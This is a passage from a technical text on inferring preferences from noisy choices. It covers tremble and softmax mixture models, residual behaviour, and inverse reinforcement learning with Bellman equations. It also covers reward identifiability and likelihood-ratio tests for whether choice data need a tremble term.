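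Without a rival hypothesis, the fit can explain any number of beef lunches with a larger ε. Predicting beef at 10% of lunches would require raising ε to 0.50, but the model would then also predict the £6 soup and the beetroot salad at about 10% each. If the woman never takes either, uniform trembles can't explain the beef lunches.

### Errors that are not uniform

Real slips may not be uniform either. Someone in a hurry is more likely to pick up the plate next to the one she wanted than a plate at the far end of the counter. To allow for this, the observer can replace the uniform term with a general one:

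P(a|S) = (1−ε)·exp(βu(a)) / Σ exp(βu(b)) + ε·R(a|S)

where R can be any set of probabilities that add up to one over the choice set. The extra term then describes residual behaviour, which includes slips and anything else that the preference part of the model doesn't explain.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, put no restrictions on R and find the largest share of the data that a model could account for. They write the observed choice frequencies as λ times the model's predictions plus 1−λ times the residual R. Because the residual can't have negative frequencies, λ times a predicted frequency can't exceed the observed one. The largest possible λ is therefore the smallest ratio of observed to predicted frequency across all options and choice sets. The best version of the model makes this smallest ratio as large as possible.

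In one application of the method, 87 people chose between nine lotteries, and their answers were pooled to give 87 choices for each of the 36 pairs. A single preference order without noise accounts for 51% of the data, and adding a uniform tremble raises this to 68%. Softmax without a tremble accounts for 74%, and a random preference model with a standard form of risk aversion accounts for 78%. The measure does not penalize flexibility, so part of the improvement may come from extra parameters. The tremble model's ε is 0.51, which is far too high to reflect only slips. Much of it probably reflects differences in taste between people whom the model treats as one agent.

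One pair of lotteries shows how uneven the residual can be. The first lottery pays £20 or £15 with equal probability, and the second pays £20, £15 or £12 with equal probability. The first dominates the second, since it has a better chance of paying £20 and never pays less than £15. Yet participants chose the second lottery 17% of the time. The random preference model gives these choices a probability of zero, so they must all come from the residual, which gives the dominated lottery a probability of 80% in this pair. A uniform tremble would give it only 50% and would need an ε of 0.34 to produce the same number of choices. Some participants had a time limit, and it takes a moment's thought to see that one lottery dominates the other, so many of these choices may have been misjudgements rather than slips.

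Maximum likelihood predicts such rare choices less accurately. It averages over all the pairs and gives the tremble model an ε of 0.68, which predicts that people will take the dominated lottery 34% of the time, twice the observed rate. The separation method predicts 26%. Apesteguia and Ballester also left out each pair in turn and predicted it from the others. With the tremble model, both methods overestimated how often people would take a lottery in 29 cases. Separation was closer in all 11 where people took the lottery at most 25% of the time, while maximum likelihood was closer in the other 18. An observer mainly interested in choices that should almost never happen could therefore run both methods.

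The separation method works better on long records than on short ones because it requires every option to have a positive observed frequency. If the woman happens never to take one dish in a record of 20 lunches, that dish has an observed frequency of zero. Softmax and the tremble model with ε above zero both give the dish a positive probability, so the smallest ratio is zero and, by this method, they explain none of the data.

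A free residual also makes preferences harder to infer. With a uniform tremble, an agent that takes A more often than B must prefer A. With a free residual, an agent that takes A 58 times in 100 may still prefer B. If 20 of the 100 choices are residual and all 20 are A, the agent took B in 42 of the other 80 and A in only 38. Even with unlimited data, the observer can be sure that the agent prefers A only if it takes A more than (1+ε)/2 of the time, which is 60% when ε = 0.2.

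The same freedom makes it possible to explain cycles that uniform trembles can't. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) gives an exact condition for choice data to consist of a random preference model plus a free residual with share ε. In the earlier example of a persistent cycle, the proportions for the three links add up to 2.1, just above the 2 that a mixture of preference orders can reach. A residual that always follows the cycle reaches 3. Setting 2(1−ε) + 3ε equal to 2.1 gives a residual share of 10%. The observer can then still assume that the agent has preference orders, but this leaves a tenth of its behaviour unexplained.

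Apesteguia and Ballester suggest looking for structure in the residual, the part of the choices that a model without noise leaves unexplained. If the residual excludes the best option and spreads evenly over the others, the observer should add a tremble. If it follows a different preference order, the choices may reflect two sets of tastes. If it looks disorderly, the observer can apply the separation method again to the residual.

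Many apparent errors have a structure. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) examined 82 people whose choices were incompatible with rational choice. For 77 of them, at least one of the paper's models of shortlisting and limited attention fits perfectly. In these models, a person discards or overlooks some options before comparing the rest, and so may pass over a better one. Because flexible models can fit almost any record of choices, the paper also checks how often each model fits simulated subjects. A good fit to people supports a model only if that model usually fails to fit the simulated subjects.

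Some unpredictability may remain even under a very flexible model. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) compared neural networks with a logistic model of people's choices in an experiment on exploration. The networks captured structure that the logistic model missed, but choices in the long-horizon condition, where people had more decisions left, remained less predictable. These choices may be partly random, or they may depend on something the experimenters didn't measure.

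A small residual in pooled data doesn't show that the individuals are consistent. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) shows that a population's choices can fit a random preference model perfectly even if some, or in one example all, of its members are irrational. Suppose half the population always takes A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other half always does the reverse. Each pair then splits evenly, as it would if half the people ranked the options ABC and half ranked them CBA. The observer has to look at individual records to tell these two populations apart.

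### What to do about a ruled-out choice

The observer should list the choices in order of tremble responsibility, calculated under the preferences in question, before refitting the utilities. Suppose the record covers 100 lunches, ε is 0.05, and seven choices have a responsibility above 0.9: five of beef, one of the £6 soup and one of the beetroot salad. If the observer refits first, and the fit can raise the utility of beef until it predicts five beef lunches in 100, the responsibility for each beef lunch drops to 0.2 and they no longer stand out.

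The next step is to check whether any option repeats. A uniform tremble should produce each of these three dishes about once in 100 lunches. The probability that at least one of them appears five or more times is only about 1%, so there is probably another explanation for the beef. The soup and the salad appear exactly as often as expected.

Before concluding that the woman likes beef, the observer should check the choice set. If beef was the only dish left on those five days, her lunches are not evidence of her preferences. The observer may also have mislabeled an option, such as by recording a plant-based burger as beef. If a dish was available but hidden behind a pillar, she may never have compared it with the others.

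If a person chooses something that wasn't on the observer's list of options, the observer should add it to every choice set in which it was available, including those where she didn't choose it. Adding it only to the sets where she chose it would exaggerate how much she likes it. Each added option also makes a tremble less likely to land on any one of the others. With six options instead of five, a vegetarian would take the beef by mistake at 0.83% of lunches instead of 1%.

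If the choice set was right and she keeps choosing the beef, the observer should add a hypothesis under which she sometimes wants it, and compare it with the original as in the 20-lunch example. The observer should treat runs of odd choices separately, since one slip may lead to the next. Isolated choices such as the £6 soup and the salad can be accepted as slips, but they should stay in the record. They hardly affect the estimated utilities, and deleting them would make the estimate of ε too low.

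## Sequences of actions in which one step affects the next

In the examples so far, one choice had no effect on the next. What the woman ate on Monday didn't change what the canteen served on Tuesday. But drivers, robots and chess players often choose an action mainly for what it lets them do later, so its utility depends on what they expect to happen afterwards.

Suppose a hiker at a fork can reach a hut in five steps along a cliff edge or in nine steps inland. Each step has a reward of −1, and turning onto either path has a reward of 0. An observer who looked only at the immediate reward for turning would predict that the hiker is equally likely to take either path. To predict that the hiker prefers the short path, the observer has to add up the rewards for the steps that follow.

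### Action values

The usual framework is a Markov decision process. A state s describes everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, such as the hiker's position. In each state the agent picks an action a from the available set A(s), receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of what follows:

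Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

The sum is over possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in state s′. If the agent will act perfectly from then on, V(s′) is the highest action value in s′, and the formula is called the Bellman equation. With γ = 1, the hiker's action values at the fork are −5 for the cliff path and −9 for the inland path.

In the mixture, Q replaces u and A(s) replaces the choice set:

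P(a|s) = (1−ε)·exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)) + ε/|A(s)|

With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the hiker takes the cliff path 93% of the time. If trembles are independent, the probability of a series of actions is the product of P(a|s) over its steps. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, give the version without a tremble. They apply softmax to the action values, multiply the resulting probabilities over the steps, and use Bayes' rule to get a posterior probability for each possible reward function. The observer can leave out known transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), because they multiply the likelihood of every reward function by the same amount.

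### The inference loop

The observer can't read Q from the record, because Q depends on the unknown rewards. The usual solution is a loop:

1. Propose a reward function, for example a cost per step and a cost of falling.
2. Solve for the action values that it implies in every state.
3. Score the observed actions by adding up ln P(a|s).
4. Change the reward function to raise the score, and repeat until the score stops improving.

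The second step takes most of the computing time. One method starts from a guess for V and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, so if γ is 0.99, it can take about 460 rounds to reduce the error a hundredfold. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend policy iteration when γ is close to one. Policy iteration takes only a few rounds, but each one solves a system with as many equations as there are states.

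Their review connects two fields that developed this loop separately. Economists call it dynamic discrete choice and use it to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning and use it to train machines from demonstrations. The largest published application the reviewers know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters.

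For the fourth step, the observer needs to know how each action affects the score. If θ is a parameter of the reward function, an action a in state s pulls on it with strength

(1−r)·β·[∂Q(s,a)/∂θ − average of ∂Q(s,b)/∂θ]

where r is the action's tremble responsibility and the average uses the softmax probabilities. As in one-shot choices, an action that is probably a slip has little influence. Because Q includes later rewards, however, one action can be evidence about places the agent never visits. When the hiker turns towards the cliff, for example, the observer learns something about how much the hiker dislikes the longer walk inland.

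The observer has to decide whether the agent foresees its own noise, whether a tremble affects a single step or a whole trajectory, and whether one tremble makes another more likely.

### Whether the agent foresees its own noise

The value of the next state depends on how the agent expects to act there. Suppose that on one square of the cliff path, the action values are 0 for going on, −1 for each of two wasted moves, and −100 for stepping over the edge. With β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the value of being on that square is:

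| What the agent expects of itself | V(s) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | highest Q | 0 |
| Softmax choice reflecting changing tastes | (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ) | 0.12 |
| Softmax choice reflecting errors | average Q under softmax | −0.21 |
| Softmax errors and trembles | (1−ε) × average Q under softmax + ε × plain average of Q | −2.74 |

Ho and colleagues and the earliest Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning both use the first version, in which the agent chooses noisily now but plans as though it will make no mistakes later. This may describe an overconfident person, and it is convenient because the optimal action values don't depend on β or ε.

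The second version is called the soft Bellman equation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives it for tasks of fixed length, where the observer works backwards from the last step. At the last step, Q is the reward. At every earlier step, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. This logarithm is never lower than the maximum, so the agent expects to benefit from its own randomness.

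*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives two interpretations of this benefit. Either the agent receives a bonus for the entropy (unpredictability) of its choices, or each action carries a random extra reward that the agent sees before choosing but the observer never sees. Both interpretations predict the same choices, but Rawat and Rust favour the second for people, since it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Under the second interpretation, a hiker who takes the longer path one day has a good reason, such as wanting to see the flowers there.

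The third version treats the noise as error and averages over it. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) calculates action values this way, using the agent's own softmax policy instead of taking the maximum. The second and third versions differ by exactly the entropy of the choice divided by β, which is 0.33 in the table.

The cliff is dangerous only in the last version. Under softmax alone, the probability of stepping over the edge is about e^−200, so a softmax agent has no reason to avoid the edge, even if it foresees its own noise. With a tremble, the agent goes over the edge with probability ε/4, or 2.5%, at every step. Over five steps, the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.975^5, or 11.9%. If a fall adds 100 to the cost of the trip and other slips add nothing, the cliff path has an expected cost of 16.9, compared with 9 for the inland path. A hiker who foresees trembles should therefore go inland,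 while one who expects to walk perfectly should take the cliff path.

An observer who makes the wrong assumption can therefore misread the hiker's goal. Suppose the hiker usually goes inland. If the observer assumes that the hiker expects to walk perfectly, a dislike of falling can't explain the choice, so the observer must conclude that the hiker likes something about the inland path enough to walk four extra steps. If the hiker does foresee trembles, the same behaviour shows only that the hiker considers a fall worse than walking about 34 steps. The opposite mistake is more worrying. If an overconfident hiker takes the cliff path, an observer who assumes foresight concludes that the hiker hardly minds falling.

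The observer can test for foresight by changing the danger while keeping the best route the same. If the hiker switches to the cliff path after a railing goes up along the cliff, they were probably allowing for slips.

### Branches and misfitting planners

Perfect-play action values and the soft Bellman equation also give different choice probabilities when nothing is dangerous. Suppose four equally long routes lead to a shop. One starts to the left, and the other three start to the right and separate later. Softmax over perfect-play action values makes left and right equally likely, so the left route has probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The soft Bellman equation adds ln(3)/β to the value of going right, so each route has probability 1/4.

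Rawat and Rust call the first pattern label bias and consider it a defect. It is a defect if the three routes on the right are really different. But if they differ only in which side of the pavement the agent uses, the soft Bellman equation has the red bus/blue bus problem, and the agent appears to like going right because the observer drew the map in more detail there. If an agent splits evenly between left and right, an observer using the soft Bellman equation will infer that the left route is better by 1.1/β.

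Noise estimates also depend on how well the observer has modelled the agent's planning. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026) asked people to choose repeatedly among three fictitious airlines, whose flights were either on time or delayed. The route changed after several flights, and an airline's record on earlier routes partly predicted its performance on the new one. The study compared a planner that started afresh on each route, one that carried over everything it had learned along with all the remaining uncertainty, and simpler ones that represented the uncertainty by a few random draws.

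They scored each planner by the probability it gave to people's actual choices, with ε-greedy noise added. The planner with a single draw fit best. More draws brought planning closer to the full calculation, but the fit got worse and it took more noise to match people's behaviour. The single-draw planner also fit best with softmax noise. Some of the noise in the fuller models therefore came from a mismatch between how they planned and how people did. An observer who finds a high ε in a sequential task should try a simpler planner before deciding that the agent is careless.

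### One tremble per step or per trajectory

So far, each step has had its own chance of a tremble. The observer could instead assume that the agent either acts deliberately throughout or moves at random throughout. The likelihood of a trajectory is then

(1−ε) × product of softmax probabilities + ε × product of 1/|A(s)|

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps with four moves available at each, and ε is 0.1. It makes 19 sensible moves and one move whose action value is 10 below the best (with β = 1). If the model applies a tremble at each step, the odd move has a tremble responsibility of 0.998, and the observer treats it as a slip. If the model applies one tremble to the whole trajectory, the probability that the agent was moving at random is about two in a billion, because 19 sensible moves are so unlikely by chance. The observer then treats the odd move as deliberate, which distorts the inferred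 rewards.

The trajectory version does better when some records are worthless, such as when a survey participant clicks through a whole task without reading it. If 15 of 20 moves are ruled out, this version gives the record a probability more than 100 billion times as high as the step version does. The observer can then discount that participant without raising ε for everyone else. When a data set contains both careless participants and occasional slips, the observer can use both kinds of tremble, with a separate rate for each.

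People can also choose the wrong goal. Someone who sets off for the wrong meeting room may walk there efficiently. Neither version fits this well, because both assume that a tremble produces random moves. The observer could instead assume that a tremble selects a random goal, which the agent then pursues competently.

### Lapses that last

An agent that loses concentration often stays distracted for a while. Suppose its goal is to the east, four moves are available at each step, and it goes west three times in a row. The inferred rewards rule out each of those moves. If trembles are independent and ε is 0.1, the probability of the three moves is

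(0.1/4)³ = 0.000016

Now suppose that an attentive agent has a 0.05 probability of starting a lapse at each step, and that a lapse continues to the next step with probability 0.9. During a lapse, the agent moves at random. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × (1/4)³ = 0.0006

which is about 40 times as high. Part of the increase comes from more trembling overall, since this agent spends a third of its time in lapses. But persistence matters even when the overall rate is the same. If lapses continue with probability 0.9 but take up only 10% of all steps, the probability of the three moves at a randomly chosen point in the record is 0.0013, about 80 times as high as with independent trembles.

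This can change the inferred goal. Suppose the agent might instead have wanted to visit something to the west. The three moves favour that explanation by about 51,000 to 1 if trembles are independent, but by only about 1,400 to 1 if lapses persist as in the first example. An observer who initially put the odds against a western goal at 10,000 to 1 would now consider it about five times as probable as the eastern goal under the independent model, but only about one-seventh as probable under the persistent model.

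Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, show how to fit lapses of this kind. Let λ be the probability, just before a step, that the agent is in a lapse. The method uses the ordinary mixture formula with λ in place of ε, and updates λ after every action:

next λ = c·r + b·(1−r)

where r is the tremble responsibility of the action the agent just took, b is the probability that a lapse begins, and c is the probability that it continues. Independent trembles are the special case in which b and c both equal ε. The method therefore adds only one parameter to the fit and almost no computing time.

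In the example, if the agent's goal is to the east, its first step west is practically certain to be a lapse, so λ rises from 0.05 to 0.90. If the agent then takes three good steps, the probabilities that it took them during a lapse are 0.69, 0.31 and 0.10, because random moves are sometimes good. With independent trembles, each would be 0.03. Under the persistent model, the observer therefore gives less weight to everything the agent does just after a slip.

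Li and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated agents that learned which of two options gave a reward more often. The better option switched every 50 trials, and each agent chose at random for one stretch of its 500 trials. A constant ε underestimated the agents' performance when they were engaged and overestimated it during the lapse. The changing λ gave more accurate estimates of the agents' learning rates, although its advantage was small when lapses took up less than a fifth of the experiment.

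The benefits were smaller in real data. Refitting four published data sets, with 794 human and animal subjects in total, produced a statistically significant group-level improvement in two of them. The fit improved by around 1% or less for most subjects, but by a great deal for a few. In two of the data sets, the estimated β also increased, as it should if periods of distraction had distorted the estimate when ε was held constant. The method assumes that an agent keeps learning during a lapse even though it isn't using what it knows, which seems doubtful for someone who has stopped looking at the screen.

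Real lapses may also not be random. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, found that mice switch between an engaged strategy and several biased ones, and that each can last tens to hundreds of trials. A later analysis of 123 mice, *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, found two engaged states and two disengaged states with strong biases. If a lapsing agent in the example went west 70% of the time, the probability of the three moves would be 0.014, more than 20 times as high as with uniform lapses. An observer who expected uniform lapses might mistake this habit for a preference.

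A model with persistent lapses can also misclassify deliberate behaviour as a lapse. Ho and colleagues asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which deducted points. One group just did the task, and the other knew that a partner would watch their moves to learn which colours were safe. The second group took roundabout routes through the safe colours and sometimes looped back and forth between them. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from these routes than from the first group's efficient ones. An observer who assumed that people were only trying to reach the goal would mistake the loops for lapses and, by discounting them, lose the most informative part of the record.

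### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

The observer can't identify the zero point of utility in a one-shot choice, and a sequential problem has one such unknown for every state. For example, on a grid with 100 squares and four moves on each, a reward function has 400 numbers. The choice probabilities provide only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities on each square must add up to one.

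The missing numbers correspond to what is called potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and change the rewards to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)·h(s′) − h(s)

Every action value in state s then falls by the same amount, h(s), so the choice probabilities don't change. This is true for every version of V in the table above, with or without trembles.

For example, suppose the left path leads to a viewpoint and then to the hut. An observer could add 10 to the reward for turning left and subtract 10 from the reward for every move away from the viewpoint. With γ = 1, these changes cancel out, so the hiker's predicted behaviour stays the same. But if a landslide reroutes the left path straight to the hut, the extra 10 for turning left is no longer cancelled, and the original and altered reward functions make different predictions even though they fit the old behaviour equally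 well.

In an extreme case, a reward function can explain choices without any planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, with β = 1, the reward function r(s,a) = ln P(a|s) always fits softmax behaviour perfectly. If the hiker takes the cliff path 98.2% of the time, this function gives turning towards the cliff a reward of −0.018 and turning inland a reward of −4.018, and nothing afterwards has any value. These rewards explain the choice at the fork without using the length of either path.

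To get a unique answer, the observer must fix one number per state, usually by choosing an action whose reward is known in every state, such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust describe a study that set the reward for quitting at zero for people reading serial fiction. The paper on classification and regressions allows a more general rule, in which the observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. If the observer also knows γ and the transition probabilities, either rule leaves only one reward function that fits the behaviour under the soft Bellman equation. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model will still fit the old behaviour perfectly but may fail when the environment changes. Watching the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities is safer, and identifies the rewards up to a constant.

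Some questions can be answered without identifying a unique reward function. As long as the environment stays the same, reward functions that differ only by potential shaping give the same difference in value between any two policies. Even ln P(a|s), used as the reward function, is enough to compare two routes on the existing map.

Softmax behaviour is still more informative than perfect behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that if an agent never makes a mistake, its choices only restrict the rewards to those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. With softmax noise, the choices also show how much the action values differ, since the log-odds of two actions equal β times the difference in their values.

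Adding a tremble breaks this link. If a hiker on the edge goes on 92.5% of the time and steps off 2.5% of the time, the log-odds of going on rather than stepping off are 3.6. An observer who ignores trembles will conclude that falling is worse than going on by only 3.6/β, even if the true difference is 100. The method based on ln P(a|s) requires every action to have a positive probability. Trembles guarantee this, so the calculation will return the wrong rewards without raising an error.

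If the rewards are unrestricted, the observer can't estimate ε from the same behaviour either. Any sufficiently small ε fits equally well, as with a single choice set, because some reward function explains the choices that trembles don't. Fixing one reward in each state gives a unique reward function for each value of ε, but it doesn't identify ε, however many states the observer watches.

Restricting the rewards can solve the problem. If the observer assumes one fixed penalty per step and another per fall, a few numbers must account for the hiker's behaviour on hundreds of squares. The squares along the edge then provide the easy choices that reveal the tremble rate. The timing of errors can also help. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, softmax errors and independent trembles should be no more common just after an error than at other times in the same state. Runs of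 errors therefore suggest lapses, unless the agent temporarily changed its goal or responded to something the observer left out of the state.

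## Testing whether the data need a tremble

The fit to the 84/84/93 record estimated ε at 0.108, but a fitting program returns some value for ε whether or not the agent ever trembled. To find out whether the data need a tremble, the observer should make four checks in this order: recover known parameters from simulated choices, compare fits with and without ε, predict choices that neither fit has used, and inspect the errors on pairs with a wide gap. The first check requires no choices from the agent, so the observer can make it while the questions can still be changed.

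### Recovering known parameters

In a recovery test, the observer picks values for the utilities and ε, simulates an agent with those values, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. The simulated agent must face the same choice sets as the real one, each the same number of times. Ideally, the observer simulates some agents that tremble and some that don't, and fits every record both with and without ε.

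A normal approximation roughly predicts the simulation results for three pairs with 100 choices each. If the agent has gaps of 2, 2 and 4 and an ε of 0.108, about one fit in ten estimates ε as exactly zero. If the agent has gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 and never trembles, half of the fits estimate ε as zero and the other half estimate it as positive, so the average estimate is about 0.04. An observer who skipped the simulations might take an estimate of that size for a real tremble rate.

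In *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, Guo (2025), working with Karin Roelofs and Bernd Figner, measured how much random choices damage a softmax fit that has no tremble. They simulated 200 agents in a learning task with 180 choices, and 200 more in a task with 60 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They then replaced up to a quarter of the choices with random ones. Even a small share of random choices badly impaired parameter recovery, especially for the inverse temperature. Making 5% of the choices random could be enough to hide a real difference between two experimental conditions.

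Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, discuss the wider problem of interpreting fitted parameters when the model describes behaviour incompletely. One remedy is to add a tremble or lapse term, and Guo cites Nassar and Frank (2016), in *Taming the beast*, among the works on models of this kind. Guo's own remedy is to keep the softmax model and replace the log-likelihood with a measure of fit that punishes surprising choices less. One such measure replaces ln p, where p is the probability of the observed choice, with

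(p^(1−t) − 1)/(1−t)

which can't fall below −1/(1−t) when t is less than one. In Guo's simulations, measures like this recovered the parameters much better than the log-likelihood did.

However, this measure changes the estimate even for an agent that never slips. With two options, the fitted log-odds equal the observed log-odds divided by t, so when t is 0.5, an 84–16 split gives a gap of 3.3 instead of 1.66. Guo assesses recovery by correlating the true parameters with the fitted ones, which wouldn't reveal the problem because doubling every gap leaves the correlation unchanged. The observer should therefore also check whether the estimates are right on average. The measure also provides no estimate of ε and can't replace the log-likelihood in the tests below.

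### The likelihood-ratio test at the edge

The second check is to fit the model to the record twice, once with ε fixed at zero and once with ε free. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. In the 84/84/93 example, the difference is 0.84, so the statistic is about 1.7.

The usual 5% critical value for one extra parameter is 3.84. It assumes that the estimate can fall on either side of the value under test, but ε can't be negative. Suppose the agent never trembles. By chance, it will sometimes choose A over C a little less reliably than the other two pairs imply, and a positive ε will improve the fit. Equally often, it will choose A over C a little more reliably. A negative ε would then fit best, but the estimate stays at zero, so the two fits are identical and the statistic is zero.

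In large samples, the statistic is therefore zero half the time and follows the usual chi-squared distribution the other half. This halves the probability that the statistic exceeds any given positive value. To keep the rate of false alarms at 5%, the observer needs a threshold of 2.71, which an ordinary chi-squared variable exceeds 10% of the time. An observer who used 3.84 instead would raise false alarms only 2.5% of the time but would miss more real trembles.

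The same halving occurs in any test where only one direction counts as evidence. Moffatt (2020) explains in *Experimetrics* that a one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one if the estimate has the expected sign. In the example, the p-value drops from 0.19 to just under 0.10, which is mild evidence under the convention Moffatt describes. But the 300 choices don't establish that the agent trembles. Ten times as many choices in the same proportions would raise the statistic to 16.8, with a p-value of about 1 in 50,000.

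A statistic of 1.7 doesn't establish that ε is zero either. If the agent has gaps of 2, 2 and 4 and an ε of 0.108, the chance that a record of 300 choices produces a statistic above 2.71 is only a little over one in three. To raise that chance to 80%, a common target, the observer would need about 1,100 choices. Moffatt recommends using simulation to calculate such chances when no ready-made formula applies, and the observer can reuse the simulated records from the recovery test.

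Some researchers compare models by their log-likelihood minus a penalty for each parameter. Akaike's criterion, which Carbone and Hey used, subtracts one point per parameter, so the gain of 0.84 is too small to justify including the tremble. On its own, this criterion is more lenient than the 5% test, because it favours a tremble whenever the statistic exceeds 2, which happens about 8% of the time for an agent that never trembles.

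### Three versions of the test

Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, examine the three classical ways to test a parameter and apply them to choices between two options. They also extend the method to panel data, in which each person answers many questions, and test for a tremble in data from a well-known experiment. The three tests differ in which models the observer has to fit:

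| Test | Models to fit | Statistic for the 84/84/93 record | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Mixture | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood ratio | Both | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| Lagrange multiplier | Softmax alone | 1.8 | 0.09 |

The Wald test divides the estimate of ε by its standard error, here 0.108/0.076, and squares the result. It is the least reliable of the three tests because the estimate has a skewed distribution when ε is near zero.

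The Lagrange multiplier test is useful for an observer who has only an ordinary softmax program. It measures how steeply the log-likelihood would rise if ε increased slightly from zero. That slope is

Σ [1/(|Sᵢ|·qᵢ) − 1]

where qᵢ is the softmax probability of the option the agent took in choice i. A choice that the softmax fit considers less likely than a random draw adds to the slope, and any other choice reduces it. In the example, each choice of C over A adds 9.5 and each error on a neighbouring pair adds 1.7, while each choice that agrees with the preference order subtracts between 0.4 and 0.5. The total is 12.9. Its standard deviation is 9.6 for an agent that never trembles, after allowing for the fact that the observer also fitted the utilities. The ratio is 1.34, and its square is the statistic in the table.

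The seven choices of C over A contribute 67 to this total, and the 32 errors on the neighbouring pairs contribute 56. Errors on the widest gap therefore provide a disproportionate share of the evidence for a tremble, even when there are few of them.

### When 2.71 is the wrong limit

The 2.71 limit holds when the record is large, the choices are independent, and the data would identify every parameter even if ε were zero. It fails in several situations common in preference data.

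If the agent has chosen from only one pair, some gap fits the record perfectly without a tremble. The statistic is then always zero, so collecting more data can't make it significant.

If the model lets the tremble rate decline with practice, it has one parameter for the starting rate and another for the speed of the decline. When the starting rate is zero, the speed has no effect on the choices. Fitting the model then means choosing the speed that best matches the noise, so large test statistics occur more often than the standard theory predicts.

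Very wide gaps cause problems for the Lagrange multiplier test even in a simple model. A single error at a gap of 10 adds about 11,000 to the slope used in the test. The slope is either slightly negative or enormous, depending on whether such an error occurred, so a normal approximation is useless for any realistic number of choices.

Pooling choices from several people can also invalidate the limit. Moffatt warns that answers from the same person or session tend to be similar, which undermines any test that assumes independent observations.

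In most of these cases the observer can find the right limit by simulation, using a parametric bootstrap. The observer fits the softmax model without a tremble, uses that fit to simulate perhaps a thousand records with the same choice sets as the real one, then fits both models to each simulated record and calculates its likelihood-ratio statistic. The p-value is the share of simulated records with a statistic at least as high as the real record's. If the real record covers many people, each simulated record should contain the same number of people, with as much variation between them as the fit implies. The bootstrap doesn't help with the single pair, because every simulated statistic is zero too.

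### Predicting choices the fit has not seen

A likelihood-ratio test uses the same choices to fit the models and to judge them. In the third check, the observer fits both models to part of the record and compares their log-likelihoods on the rest.

A random split helps little here, just as it helped little in choosing a prior on ε. Even if the mixture is exactly right in the 84/84/93 example, it raises the log-likelihood of new choices from the same three pairs by less than 0.003 per choice, and errors in estimating ε reduce that gain. The observer should instead hold out a different type of choice.

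Suppose A, B and C are sums of money, and the agent values money in proportion to the amount. The observer fits both models to the 300 choices, then doubles the difference between A and C and asks for 100 new choices. This raises the gap between A and C from 3.00 to 6.00 in the softmax model, which predicts about one error in 400 choices. In the mixture, the gap rises from 4.00 to 8.00, and the model predicts 5.4 errors in 100 choices, nearly all of them trembles.

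The log-likelihood of the 100 new choices is 10.4 higher under the mixture than under softmax if the agent makes five errors, and 5.3 lower if it makes none. Either result would settle whether the data need a tremble, which the first 300 choices left open.

The prediction assumes that each extra pound is worth the same to the agent. If each is worth less than the last, doubling the difference in money less than doubles the gap, and a softmax agent will err more often than predicted. The observer can also quadruple the difference and see whether the error rate keeps falling.

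### Errors where the gap is wide

In the last check, the observer looks directly for errors that only a tremble can explain. The observer sorts the choices by the estimated gap between the options and tests whether the error rate keeps falling as the gap widens. If there are trembles, the error rate would level off instead.

As with the beef lunches, the observer should estimate each gap from other choices, so that the errors being examined don't affect the estimate. This is simple if the observer knows in advance that some pairs are easy.

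For such pairs, counting errors can work better than a likelihood-ratio test. Suppose 100 choices are so easy that a softmax agent would make an error only once in a thousand. The probability of two or more errors is 0.5% if the agent never trembles, but 97% if ε is 0.108. Two errors are therefore good evidence of a tremble. The pairs must be that easy, though, because at a gap of 4 a softmax agent will make two or more errors over half the time even without trembling.

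Response times provide some independent evidence. Guo notes that very fast answers can indicate choices the model should not be used to explain. Slow answers are harder to interpret, because a person who loses focus at the start of a question may recover and choose carefully. Guo adds that in learning tasks, researchers usually interpret a higher ε as random exploration. Errors at wide gaps can show that the model needs the tremble term, but the observer needs other evidence to tell whether the agent slipped or was exploring.

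### Ninety choices between lotteries

Loomes and colleagues had data suited to several of these checks. Two groups of 46 students chose between lotteries for real payment, and each student saw 45 pairs twice. In five of the pairs, one lottery dominated the other, so the better option was clear without any estimate of the student's preferences.

Students reversed their earlier choice in 18.3% of cases when they saw one of the other 40 pairs a second time. But they chose the dominated lottery only 13 times in 920 (1.4%).

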